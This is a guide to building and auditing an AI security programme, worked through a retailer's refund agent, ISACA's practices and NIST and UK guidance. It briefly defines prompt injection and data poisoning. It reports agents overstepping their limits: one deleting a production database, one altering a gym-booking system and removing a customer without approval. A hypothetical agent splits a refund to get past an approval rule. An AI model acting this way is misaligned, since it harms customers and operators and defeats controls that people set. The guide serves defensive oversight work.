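# Building and auditing an AI security programme

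## What is an AI security programme, and what does it protect?

An AI security programme is the set of roles, policies, controls and checks an organisation uses to protect its AI systems and limit the harm they can do. It covers the systems the organisation builds and those it buys. A named person, the AI security lead, runs the programme day to day, and other people check that its safeguards work. Much of the programme is ordinary information security, such as access rules, activity logs and emergency plans. AI adds two new risks: someone can steal the trained model, and a system with access to company tools can do harm that nobody intended.

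Security is one part of the wider business of governing AI. ISACA Melbourne, a chapter of the international association for people who work in IT audit, security and risk, uses "AI governance" for keeping AI systems in line with business goals, regulation and social values, and "AI security" for protecting models, data and infrastructure from attack. The US standards agency, NIST, draws another line in the draft of its Cyber AI Profile, a set of guidelines for organisations. There, securing AI systems is a separate job from using AI for cyber defence and from stopping attackers who use AI. A bank that buys an AI tool to catch phishing emails is doing cyber defence; when it asks who could tamper with the tool, it is doing AI security. (NIST has closed public comment on the draft and is reviewing the replies, now under the name *Cyber SI Profile*.)

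Besides a policy on what staff may do with AI, a programme needs people with the authority to act, tools that enforce the rules, and records of whether staff followed them. ISACA's 2026 survey of more than 3,400 digital trust professionals suggests that many organisations lack some of these. Only 12 percent of respondents said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly, and 56 percent did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system in a security incident. The figures partly reflect what respondents happened to know about their employers, but a shutdown plan is of little use if the people on duty have never heard of it.

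A single test isn't a programme either. If a company hires specialists to spend two weeks trying to trick its chatbot, they learn only how one version responded to the tricks they knew. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) judge that checks on a model's own behaviour go out of date fastest, because new models and new ways of tricking them keep arriving. They expect findings about logging, access control and monitoring to last longer, and findings about who holds decision rights to last longest. ISACA's *Unlock Safe AI Acceleration With Clear Governance* accordingly advises budgeting for staff, specialist tools and continuous training as sustained work.

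### Assets and threats

Five kinds of asset recur throughout the subject:

- Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its owner's safeguards.
- Training data shapes what the model does, and it may contain personal or confidential material.
- Prompts and customer data include what users type, the standing instructions a developer gives the model, and the files the system reads while it works.
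- Credentials held by AI agents are the passwords and digital keys that let these programs, which use a model to take actions such as editing files or sending email, into other systems.
- Outside systems that an agent can reach may belong to customers, suppliers or complete strangers, who never agreed to bear the risk.

Some of the threats involve an attacker. An outsider or a disloyal employee may steal the weights or the data by copying them. An attacker who cannot reach the files may still reconstruct some of what a model does by querying it many times. Data poisoning means planting false or malicious examples in the training data so that the model learns the wrong behaviour. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text the system will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. A compromised supplier passes on a model, dataset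 or piece of software that someone has tampered with.

Staff usually leak confidential material by pasting it into an AI tool that their organisation does not control, with no attacker involved. ISACA's white paper *The Promise and Peril of the AI Revolution: Managing Risk* (2023) cites Samsung, whose employees accidentally gave away proprietary information by using ChatGPT. It also describes leaks within businesses that loaded internal records into an AI tool, which employees could then ask for their colleagues' salaries.

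The remaining threat is unintended action, where the model does something harmful that no one asked for. *Five Key Considerations for Securing Agentic AI* (Pironti, 2026) cites the PocketOS incident of April 2026, in which an AI agent deleted an organisation's entire production database, the live data its service ran on. Pironti is concerned about privileged access, because the damage an agent can do depends heavily on what its owner has given it permission to use. A programme designed only to keep intruders out would miss this kind of accident.

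### Deployers and frontier developers

A deployer is an organisation, such as a bank, hospital or retailer, that uses AI systems in its own work or products, usually systems built by others. An ISACA representative suggested in an interview with BizTech (2026) that the biggest threat to an organisation may now be "the AI system they just installed", arguing that many organisations install AI without understanding its risks and so cannot choose the right controls. A typical deployer has no model weights to guard, because the supplier keeps them. It is exposed through the data it feeds in, the permissions it grants and the suppliers it depends on, and it can see little of how those suppliers trained or tested the model.

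A frontier developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. It has most of a deployer's problems and some much larger ones. Gomez and colleagues note that recent models have crossed the developers' own capability thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons development, which triggered stronger security under the companies' safety frameworks. The theft of such a model would therefore endanger the public as well as harm the developer commercially. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests does not solve this because, as Gomez and colleagues also note, controls on a model's behaviour do not stop someone from taking its weights.

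A deployer can do much of its checking before it switches a system on. But a frontier developer faces risks even before it releases a model, because staff can misuse the model, thieves can steal it, and the model itself can act harmfully while the company uses it internally.

The roles of developer and deployer overlap. A frontier developer that uses its own models to work on its own code is also a deployer, often of versions that nobody outside the company has examined. A deployer that downloads a model's weights and runs them on its own machines takes on part of a developer's job. Still, the two roles call for different amounts of protection and, as later sections show, very different kinds of audit.

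### Controls, claims and audits

A retailer whose AI agent handles refunds might set a rule in its payment software that an employee must approve any refund above £500 before money moves. This rule is a control, meaning a specific technical or procedural measure that prevents, detects or limits a specific risk. *Addressing Control Gaps in Agentic AI Governance* (Kale, 2026) lists human approval of high-impact actions, logging of what agents do, and role-based access (permissions that depend on the agent's job) as controls that companies using agents commonly have. Internal auditors use the word more broadly. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) defines a control as any action that management, the board or others take to manage risk and make the organisation more likely to achieve its goals.

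A claim is a statement by the organisation that a control exists and does a stated job. The retailer might claim that since January no refund above £500 has gone out without approval. Evidence is anything that helps show whether the claim is true. Here, that includes the settings in the payment software, a comparison of the refund and approval logs, and the result of trying to issue a large refund without approval. If the retailer keeps no logs, it won't be able to show that the control worked all year, even if it did.

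Internal audit is a check by staff who do not run the controls they examine and who report to the board. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) stresses that the term refers to a particular unit of the organisation, not to every audit done in-house. The retailer's software team is therefore not doing internal audit when it reviews its own refund rule, though the review may be useful.

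An external audit is a check by an independent outside body against stated criteria, using non-public evidence. Non-public evidence matters because someone who reads only a company's published reports can find contradictions in them but cannot compare them with the logs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) covers this kind of third-party assessment of the safety and security practices of leading AI companies.

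Internal and external audits both provide assurance, which is the degree of confidence in a conclusion that the audit justifies. Gomez and colleagues see a trade-off between the two. Internal auditors should have unrestricted access to company information, which lets them check more deeply and continuously than most external auditors can. External auditors' independence is less open to doubt, but each one who sees sensitive technical material increases the risk that it leaks.

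### The three-lines model

The standard way companies arrange these duties predates the current worry about AI. The IIA (2020) published its Three Lines Model as a revision of the earlier "three lines of defense". On 8 July 2026 it replaced that paper with a new version, available among its *Statements of Position*. Mims (2026) reports in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the core structure is unchanged.

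Managers and operating staff form the first line. They own the risk and run the controls. At the retailer, these are the team responsible for the refund agent and the employees who approve large refunds. Risk and compliance specialists form the second line. They advise the first-line teams, monitor them and challenge their decisions. ISACA's guidance on governance describes an "AI risk desk" of this kind, which supplies common assessment methods and tracks AI risk across the enterprise. Internal audit is the third line. It tests whether the controls work and whether the specialists' oversight is effective.

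All three lines answer to the board, but by different routes. Operating staff report through management, as do most risk specialists, although some also have a direct line to the board. The head of internal audit reports to the board, which hires and fires that person, approves the audit plan and should meet the auditors without management present. Under the IIA's safeguards, internal auditors also make no management decisions and give no assurance on any activity they run or have recently run. The IIA considers risk specialists never fully independent of management, even those with a direct line to the board. A clean report from a risk team should therefore carry less weight than the same report from internal audit. External auditors are outside the three lines and add to their work, often because a law or regulator requires it.

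The numbered lines all work at the same time, and they don't each need their own department. Under the model, one person can hold both operating and risk duties, as will usually be necessary at a small deployer. Internal audit is not compulsory for every organisation.

In 2022, *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* found that big technology companies typically had internal audit teams, but these often neglected AI's risks to society. Medium-sized research labs usually had no such team. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) argued for creating one, but acknowledged that audit slows work down, that senior management can capture it, and that it depends on auditors' ability to recognise bad practices. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues still found little evidence that assurance at frontier developers extended beyond narrow technical questions to how the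 companies were run.

### ISACA's eight practices

The three-lines model settles who checks whom, and leaves open what a programme should contain. An early list for ordinary companies appeared in ISACA's 2023 white paper, under the heading "Building AI Security Programs". ISACA presented it as the last of four steps, after identifying AI's benefits, identifying its risks and adopting continuous risk management. The practices, in the 2023 wording, are these:

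| Practice | What ISACA asks for | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|
| Trust but verify | People validate AI output before the organisation relies on it | Security and quality |
| Design acceptable use policies | Rules on how staff may use AI, with training and approval chains | Security |
| Designate an AI lead | An analyst or project manager who tracks AI and keeps the company's plan for it | Organisational |
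| Perform a cost analysis | A comparison of the gains with the price of tools and their controls | Financial |
| Adapt and create cybersecurity programs | Access limits, filters, incident response and continuity plans | Security |
| Mandate audits and traceability | Ways to trace where a tool gets its data and how it reaches decisions | Security and trustworthiness |
| Develop a set of AI ethics | Standards of conduct, such as telling clients when AI did the work | Wider |
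| Societal adaptation | Retraining for displaced workers, and education about deepfakes and AI errors | Wider |

About half the list is security in the usual sense. The AI lead and the cost analysis support that work but don't protect anything themselves, while ethics and societal adaptation belong to broader governance. Two of the labels can also be misleading. "Trust but verify" is about the output of AI tools, and the "audits" in the sixth practice are of a model's data and decisions. The list hardly covers audits that test whether a company's controls work.

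The list is also meant for deployers, and it was written when the tools were chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Bard. None of the eight practices covers guarding model weights or limiting what an agent may do on its own. ISACA updated the white paper in 2026. According to its April 2026 newsletter, the revision has modernised sources and examples and a new section on quantum-enabled AI. ISACA says the revision also takes account of AI agents and post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption that should withstand quantum computers.

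## What does "trust but verify" require in practice?

The first of ISACA's eight practices borrows a Russian proverb, *doveryai, no proveryai*. Suzanne Massie, a writer on Russian culture, taught it to Ronald Reagan in the 1980s, and he used it often in his dealings with the Soviet Union. Reagan (1987) repeated it in *Remarks on Signing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, when he welcomed the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev to the White House. "You repeat that at every meeting," Gorbachev replied. Reagan said he liked it, then described the treaty's inspections.

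### How the INF Treaty did it

The INF Treaty bound the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side had to give the other a list of its missiles, launchers and sites, and update it every six months. Inspectors compared the list with what they found on the ground. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 1993) reports that the Americans could send ten-person teams to 130 Soviet sites, and the Soviets could visit 31 American ones. Each country could also keep up to 30 inspectors living beside one of the other's missile plants, where they watched the gates around the clock.

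Inspectors can't count missiles until both sides agree on what counts as one. The *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (U.S. Department of State, 1987) defines this in its counting rules. If a country stored a missile in separate stages, the longest stage counted as a whole missile. A launch canister also counted as a missile unless its owner could prove it held no missile.

The short-notice visits gave hosts little time to clean up a site before inspectors arrived. A team gave 16 hours' notice of its arrival in the country but did not have to name the site until at least four hours after landing. The hosts then had an hour to stop any missiles from leaving the site and nine hours to get the inspectors there. But inspectors could look only into spaces big enough to hold a missile, stage, launcher or related equipment. They examined the missiles from the outside, and their hosts took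 the photographs. The *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* explains that the visits were also meant to protect military and intelligence facilities that the treaty did not cover. An AI company has a similar problem when it lets in auditors while guarding its model weights.

The right to inspect lasted 13 years, until 2001. The United States announced in October 2018 that it would withdraw, citing Russian noncompliance, and the treaty lapsed in August 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). Because inspections had ended in 2001, they were little help in judging what Russia had done since.

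### Zero trust

The newer network security slogan "zero trust" sounds like a rejection of "trust but verify". Companies used to guard the edge of their network and give broad access to anyone who got inside. In *Zero Trust Architecture*, a NIST publication, Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) instead assume that an attacker is already inside. The system decides on access for each session, based on who is asking, from what device and for what purpose, and grants only the permissions the task needs. Access to one system does not grant access to another, so logging in to the payment software would not give a refund agent the right to read the customer database.

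"Trust but verify" and zero trust differ mainly in timing. "Trust but verify" usually lets the other party act and checks afterwards or at intervals, whereas zero trust requires a check before access. Under both principles, a good record or a familiar name is not enough, and some trust remains. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty cannot be eliminated, and compare the remaining trust to an airport boarding area, where everyone past the security checkpoint can walk freely. They advise making that area as small as possible.

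Zero trust also leaves much unchecked, because it only controls who can access what. An agent with valid credentials and the right permissions can still refund the wrong customer, so a company that uses agents needs to verify their work as well as their access.

### Outputs, suppliers and controls

An organisation has to verify the outputs of its AI tools, what its suppliers tell it, and whether its own controls work, and different people do these checks.

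| What to verify | Who checks | Against what | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's outputs | The employee who will rely on them, helped by automated checks | Source documents, business records or a written quality standard | Before use if an error would be costly, otherwise by regular random sample |
| The supplier's claims | The buyer's security and purchasing staff | The contract, independent reports and the buyer's own tests | Before purchase, at renewal and when the supplier changes the model |
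| The organisation's own controls | The team that runs each control, then internal audit | The control as written, and records of its operation | Continuously by the team, and by internal audit at intervals that depend on the risk |

People easily mistake evidence about one of these for evidence about another. A supplier's certificate is useful only for what it covers, and it cannot show that the buyer gave its agent the right permissions. A year of correct refunds does not show that the £500 approval rule works either, because the agent may never have tried to break it.

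Suppliers' claims are often the hardest to check. ISACA's *Developing Trustworthy AI* notes that some enterprises do not know what data their AI models were trained on or where it was acquired. The EU's AI Act calls on providers of general-purpose models to summarise their training content. Buyers can compare these summaries with the sales material, though a high-level summary may not show whether a particular dataset was used. Buyers can still test how the product behaves with their own data and permissions, and they should repeat those tests when the supplier changes the model, because the earlier results came from a system they no longer use.

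### Can people review every output?

ISACA warns that people may come to trust AI as they trust a calculator, and stop checking its answers. RooCloud's *Building an AI Security Program*, study material for ISACA's exam in AI security management, turns this warning into a rule that staff must validate every output, because public models keep changing and attackers keep finding ways past the models' safeguards.

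Taken literally, "trust but verify" means checking every action, which takes a lot of staff time. Suppose the retailer's agent issues 2,000 refunds a day and a person needs two minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take 67 hours a day, or about nine full-time employees, who could issue the refunds themselves instead.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that had set out to double its output with AI. By April 2026, the volume of pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues can inspect before they take effect) was 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the pool of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times. The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

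Human reviews also became thinner. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Requiring people to review everything would probably have produced even more silent approvals. The shortage of human review wasn't confined to AI-written code. He and colleagues found that changes with an AI label were about as likely as others to get a human review, after allowing for the author, the month and the size of the change.

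It is harder to say what harm this did. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They add that such measures miss many defects and incidents, and a security flaw can go unnoticed for a long time. The company was unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on the tools, so other firms may see a smaller shift.

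*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar tendency in the open-source projects of 224 organisations that work on AI. Humans reviewed about 80 percent of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes that showed signs of it. The gap disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor, so it may come from a limited number of heavy users. The review rate for people who run fleets of agents fell below 30 percent, but it had been only about 50 percent in early 2024, before agent tools were in use, so some of them were evidently already working with little review.

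*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most of the open-source changes people made together with AI closed without explicit review, and about two thirds of them came from contributors who did not own the code. Those contributors got faster approval and less scrutiny than even core members, which is close to the opposite of what a security team would want.

### Matching review to the stakes

A workable rule is to focus human review on changes where a mistake would be serious, hard to undo or unlikely to come to light later. He and his colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, set targets for how much review happens and how thorough it is, and keep track of the code that humans no longer look at. Without a decision in advance, busy reviewers end up choosing what to skip when they are short of time.

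At the retailer, a wrong answer about opening hours does little damage and the customer will soon complain, so staff can read a random sample of answers each week. For refunds up to £500, the payment software can compare every request with the original order, and staff can check a sample of the results. An employee approves each larger refund with the order record on screen. If 40 of the day's 2,000 refunds exceed £500, those approvals take 80 minutes.

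AI reviewers can take on some of the rest, but somebody has to verify them, as with any other control. He et al. note that evaluation of these tools is only beginning. One practical test is to add known errors to the review queue and count how many the tool catches. The retailer should repeat the test when either the model doing the work or the model reviewing it changes. It should be especially careful if the same model does both, since that model may miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

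### Three questions about data

To check an output, a reviewer often needs to know what went into it. RooCloud cites three questions from ISACA's guidance on traceability: where the source data came from, whether the AI or a person has altered it, and whether systematic bias is affecting the results. An organisation can answer these questions only if it has already been keeping the right records.

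Verifying the origin of data requires a record of where it came from and the path it took, which ISACA's *Data Auditing* calls lineage. A deployer can rarely produce this record for the data that trained its supplier's model, but it can for the data it feeds into the system itself. To do so, it logs which documents or database entries the system read for each answer, and which version of each.

To detect alteration, the organisation should keep a history of who changed what and when, and store a fingerprint of each important file (a short code computed from the contents, which no longer matches if someone edits the file). It should also keep the AI's original output beside the version an employee corrected, so that reviewers can tell whether the model or the employee introduced an error.

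An employer that uses AI to screen job applicants has to compare outcomes across groups to find bias, because the record of a single decision won't show it. That requires enough information about those groups, held under suitable privacy rules. ISACA's *The Role of AI in Modern Enterprises* describes a lawsuit in which an applicant alleged that a biased algorithm had screened her out, and recommends deliberate bias tests and regular audits of training data. A company that kept only the final yes or no for each applicant would struggle to answer such an allegation, even if its system was fair.

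The three questions cover data but not an agent's actions. For agents, the organisation also needs to log each action, the permission the agent used for it, and the person or event that triggered it.

### Writing a claim that someone can test

"Our agent is secure" is a claim that no check could prove false, because it does not mention anything to check. A testable version names the system, the control, the threshold for failure, the period and the evidence. For the retailer, these might be:

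- The system is the refund agent on the UK website, in every version that ran during the period.
- The control is a rule in the payment software, which holds any refund that would take the total for one order above £500 until a named employee approves it.
- The threshold is zero payments over that limit without earlier approval.
- The period is 1 July to 30 September 2026.
- The evidence is the bank's record of payments, the approval log, the history of changes to the rule, and attempts to get a large refund through without approval.

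The claim then reads: "From 1 July to 30 September 2026, the UK refund agent made no payment that took an order's refunds above £500 without an employee's prior approval." The limit applies to an order's total refunds, which serves the same purpose as the treaty's counting rules. If it applied only to individual payments, the agent could send two payments of £300 for the same order without approval and the claim would still be true.

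Suppose a checker tests whether the agent gets approval before refunding more than £500 on an order. She starts from the bank's record, since the agent's own log might leave out payments, and adds up the refunds for each order. The total passes £500 on 612 orders. In 609 cases the log shows an approval before the payment that crossed the limit. Two payments went out on an afternoon when, according to the change history, an engineer had switched the rule off for maintenance, and an employee approved them the next day. In the remaining case the agent split a refund in two, and the software let both halves through because it checked each payment separately.

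So the claim is false. The failures show that the retailer needs a rule about who may switch the control off, and that it must rebuild the control to add payments together. It can accurately report that 609 of 612 orders had prior approval. The checker could compare every order because the records were digital and complete. If she couldn't, she would need a sample and statistics to interpret it. Like the treaty's inspectors, she should copy the logs before the team knows which weeks she will examine, and choose the time of the test refunds herself.

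Someone should also question the claim itself. *Data Auditing* has the auditor ask whether the organisation picked a reasonable set of critical data before checking whether the data met the thresholds. Perhaps £500 is too high, or most of the losses come from small refunds to the same few accounts. The claim also covers only a small part of what people mean by "secure". For example, it doesn't cover whether a stranger can get the agent to reveal another customer's address, which needs a separate claim with its own test.

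### Is the phrase empty?

"Trust but verify" usually still requires some trust, because verification is seldom complete. If it were complete, the familiar complaint that verifying removes the need to trust would be right. In the treaty's first three years, each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year. Between visits, it relied on the other's declarations for most sites.

The complaint does hold for particular risks. If the payment software reliably blocks every large refund that lacks approval, the retailer doesn't need to trust the agent to respect the limit, and blocking the refund is better than checking it afterwards. The retailer still relies on the engineers who can switch the block off, and on employees to read each request before they approve it.

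The phrase also doesn't specify how much checking is enough, so an organisation can adopt it and change nothing. In 2013 the US Secretary of State, John Kerry, said the adage needed updating and proposed "verify and verify" for an agreement with Russia on Syria's chemical weapons. A company benefits more from recording, next to each claim, what nobody has checked and which manager has accepted leaving it unchecked. For the refund agent, the unchecked items would include how carefully employees read the 609 requests they approved and what data the supplier used to train the model.

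## What are the parts of a programme, and in what order are they built?

Most companies that need an AI security programme already have staff logins, activity logs and a plan for ordinary computer incidents. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) assumes this and adds what AI changes. The sensible way to build the programme is to extend each existing part to AI, in an order where each step supplies what the next one needs. For example, a company needs to know which agents it has before it can set their permissions, and it needs records of a control before an auditor can test it.

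Published guides start in different places. SC Media's trade-press guide, *How to Build an AI Security Program*, puts the inventory of systems before committees and policies, because policy work may not give a company any immediate control. The UK's AI Cyber Security Code of Practice begins with staff training. In the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, the inventory appears in the fifth of 13 principles, since the Code follows one AI system from design to disposal. That order suits a company planning its first system, but a company already running AI tools should find them first. If it finds an agent that can delete the customer database, it should remove that access the same day.

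### Finding the systems and their risks

The inventory lists every AI system and agent in use, the data each one reads, what it can decide or do, and who supplies its model. SC Media recommends three ways to compile it: watching network traffic for calls to AI services, checking which internal applications have AI features, and asking employees. Each method misses some systems. For example, network traffic won't show an AI feature that runs on a software supplier's own servers, and employees may not admit to using a tool they think the company forbids. For agents, the inventory should also include the accounts, keys and tokens they use. *Incident response preparation AI systems* (Saul, 2026) puts the inventory first among the jobs to finish before an incident. Saul manages the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers respond to incidents.

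An incomplete inventory weakens every later step, because the company will protect only the tools it knows about. SC Media's test is whether the company could produce the full list within 30 days. The company also uses the list to sort systems by risk. A system that handles regulated data, makes consequential decisions or reaches sensitive internal systems gets the full set of controls, while one that handles only public data may need just a usage policy and an occasional review.

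Each entry then needs an owner. SC Media splits the job between a business manager, who decides which uses are acceptable and how much risk to take, and a security manager, who is responsible for the technical controls. With this split, each decision has a named person behind it, and each waiver (permission to depart from the normal rules) is recorded with a reason, a substitute safeguard and a review date. When nobody owns a system, waivers go unrecorded, and an engineer who notices a problem doesn't know who is allowed to switch the system off.

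The owner starts with a risk assessment, which includes a threat model, a written account of who or what could cause harm and how. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, sorts the risks of agents into five groups. Privilege risks come from permissions that are too broad. Design and configuration risks come from a poor set-up. Behaviour risks arise when an agent reaches its goal in a way nobody intended. Structural risks arise when a fault in one component spreads to others. Accountability risks arise when nobody can work out afterwards who or what made a decision.

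The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) has since pointed to a minor real-world example of a behaviour risk. ABC News reported in August 2026 that an AI assistant had altered an Australian gym-booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and could not undo the removal. As in the PocketOS incident, there was no attacker.

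The assessment should end with a ranked list of risks and a decision on each. A company that skips the assessment tends to buy protection against the threats that salespeople mention. One possible decision is not to use an agent, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest considering whether to eliminate low-value processes instead of automating them. For example, if half of a shop's refund requests come from one confusing checkout page, fixing the page is safer than using an agent to process the refunds.

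### Rules, permissions and suppliers

Acceptable-use rules set out which AI tools employees may use, what data they may enter and how to get a new tool approved. Without clear rules, employees have to guess, and they can send confidential material to an outside company by mistake. Rules work better with technical backing. SC Media suggests filters that stop sensitive data before it reaches an AI service, or software that replaces card numbers with harmless placeholders before the data is sent.

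Most of the controls belong to a stage in a system's life. The UK Code and SC Media's guide between them cover these:

- **Data.** The company decides what the system may read, and someone approves any regulated data before it goes in. Copies count too, since a system may hold customer records in its memory or in a search database built from company documents.
- **Development.** Engineers build and adjust the system away from the live service, and keep a history of changes to its standing instructions.
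- **Deployment.** Independent testers attack the system before release, using methods specific to AI such as prompt injection.
- **Operation.** Staff install fixes, watch for changes in behaviour and test again after a major update to the model.
- **Retirement.** The company securely deletes or hands over the data and models, and cancels the credentials that went with them.

Missing one stage can undermine good work at the others. For example, retirement is easy to forget because the project team has usually moved on, and forgetting it can leave behind credentials that still work.

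Each agent also needs its own identity, as each employee does, with an expiry date and permissions limited to its task. If five agents share one key, the company can't tell from the logs which of them acted, and can't cut off one without cutting off all five. SC Media recommends that companies review agents' permissions on the same schedule as those of other privileged accounts, and check that they can withdraw any agent's access as quickly as an employee's.

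Supplier management should produce a short file on each supplier. It should record which security duties the supplier has accepted and which remain with the buyer, how much notice the supplier gives before changing the model, and whom to call during an incident. If the division of duties isn't written down, each side can reasonably believe that the other is checking for prompt injection.

### Logs, halts and reports

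SC Media recommends logging the AI's inputs and actions as structured records, which software can search for patterns. It also recommends keeping these logs for as long as other security logs, with the same protection against tampering. Without them, a company may know that 300 customers got the wrong refund but never learn why.

Incident response needs a wider definition of an incident than most companies have. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling a "control incident". National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that they define this as an agent taking significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed, and in doing so breaking the limits the operator set. The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions. The company's system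 is the source of a control incident, rather than the target as in an ordinary cyber incident. If a prompt injection caused the transactions, the agencies treat the agent as having followed instructions, so the definition doesn't cover them.

For a deployer, the difference matters mainly after the agent has stopped. Investigators of a prompt injection look for the attacker's text and how it reached the agent. In a control incident they look at the task, the permissions and the model, and blocking a malicious sender won't fix anything. Nobody will know in the first few minutes which kind of incident it is, so both need the same halt procedure.

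The ten practices are mainly for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, though deployers can use them too. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports two that suit deployers well. The operator should have a shutdown policy that covers monitoring failures as well as agent misbehaviour. Before a restart, it should check that the monitors, logs and shutdown mechanism all work. Saul advises working out in advance what the company can isolate without breaking its live service, and what the consequences of doing nothing would be. An untested halt procedure may depend on a password that only one engineer has.

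The board needs a few measures that could lead it to act. Without them, it will probably first hear about AI security after an incident. The measures might be the number of high-risk systems without an owner, how long the last halt drill took, which controls have failed since the last meeting and which repairs are overdue. The numbers of policies written or staff trained are easier to collect but much less informative. Some good measures need explaining. For example, the number of unregistered AI tools may jump because employees are breaking the rules more often, or because the security team has started looking properly.

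Assurance comes last because it needs controls to examine, but the company has to plan for it from the first step by deciding which records to keep. Assurance produces findings and deadlines for repairs. Without it, the board has to rely on what the people who run the controls report.

### How the main guidance documents fit together

NIST's documents range from broad aims to specific measures. The voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework*, published in January 2023, covers harm from AI to individuals, organisations and society, and security is only one part of it. The separate Cybersecurity Framework lists the results any security programme should achieve, under the headings govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The Cyber AI Profile applies that list to AI. According to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, the draft proposes a priority from 1 to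 3 for each result, which helps a company decide what to do first.

The control overlays are the most specific of the set. They build on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, which many organisations already use. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to one kind of system, for instance by changing a control's wording or filling in a value that the catalogue leaves open. A general requirement to disable unused accounts could become one to disable an agent's credentials within a stated number of hours.

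Much of this is unfinished. NIST is revising the 2023 framework and still working through comments on the Profile, after working sessions in April and May. It had planned to release the next draft in 2026. The overlays are further behind. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, updated in October 2026, lists five planned overlays, but the only published drafts are a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI, such as models that score loan applications. NIST has not yet published a draft of the overlay for single agents, which a company with a customer-service agent would want. NIST changed the project's name from COSAiS, which had "AI" in place of "Super Intelligence", after an executive order told federal agencies to use the new term, so readers will see both names.

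The UK and European documents are more settled. The UK government published its voluntary Code in January 2025 and divided the duties between developers and "system operators", who are roughly the same as deployers. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the Code into a technical specification, which has 13 core principles and 72 trackable ones according to UKAuthority's *ETSI publishes principles for cyber security of AI*. In January 2026 ETSI released a full European Standard, EN 304 223, with the same 13 principles (ETSI, 2026). The law firm Lewis Silkin predicts that the Code will be voluntary in name only, because regulators and claimants are likely to turn to it after an incident. A cautious deployer in the UK would plan for that.

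The government also commissioned Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which has worked scenarios, including a customer-service chatbot built on another company's model. The guide deliberately leaves out how to verify that a company meets each provision, because standards bodies have their own process for that. A company could follow every example and still have no agreed test to show a customer, so it has to write its own claims and collect its own evidence.

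Guidance from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, is most useful for deciding who does what. Its AI Controls Matrix has 18 domains and separates the "AI customer", who uses the result, from several kinds of provider, including those that supply models, applications, cloud computing and the services that connect them. Under the Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), the provider hires independent assessors at least once a year, and the customer checks their report for gaps that matter to its own use. If the assessors find a serious flaw, the provider fixes and retests it, while the customer follows the fix and checks that it deals with the risk in the customer's own set-up.

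The same logic applies to prompt injection. A model provider can make its model harder to trick, but only the customer decides what a tricked agent can do. A customer that gives the agent access to every account can't pass that risk back to the provider.

A company doesn't need to adopt all of these. A British deployer could use the ETSI standard as its main list, the Alliance's matrix when it negotiates with suppliers, and NIST's draft Profile to set priorities. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, matters mostly to companies whose customers want a certificate.

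### A customer-service agent and its control register

Suppose the retailer with the refund agent employs 2,000 people. The agent now answers customers' questions, reads their accounts and issues refunds, using a model that the retailer rents from a supplier. During the inventory, the security team finds the agent, a marketing chatbot and an old test copy of the agent that an engineer forgot to switch off. The copy's key still opens the account database, so the team disables the key that day and then continues the inventory.

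The six agencies would advise against much of this design. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* reports that they think agents should ideally do only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and handling customer accounts and payments is both risky and sensitive. The agencies also advise deploying agents incrementally. If the retailer goes ahead, it can have the agent draft refunds for the first month, with employees releasing them. It can then let the agent pay refunds of up to £50 without approval, and raise the limit to £500 only if the records look good. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* adds that the agencies want to keep human approval for high-impact actions, so refunds above £500 should always need an employee's approval.

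From the risk assessment, the retailer writes a control register. The figures here are illustrative.

| Risk | Control | Owner | Claim | Evidence | Test frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent makes a large wrong refund | Payment software holds any refund that takes an order's total above £500 until an employee approves it | Head of payments | No order's refunds passed £500 without prior approval | Bank record, approval log, history of changes to the rule | Records compared daily; trial refund monthly and after software changes |
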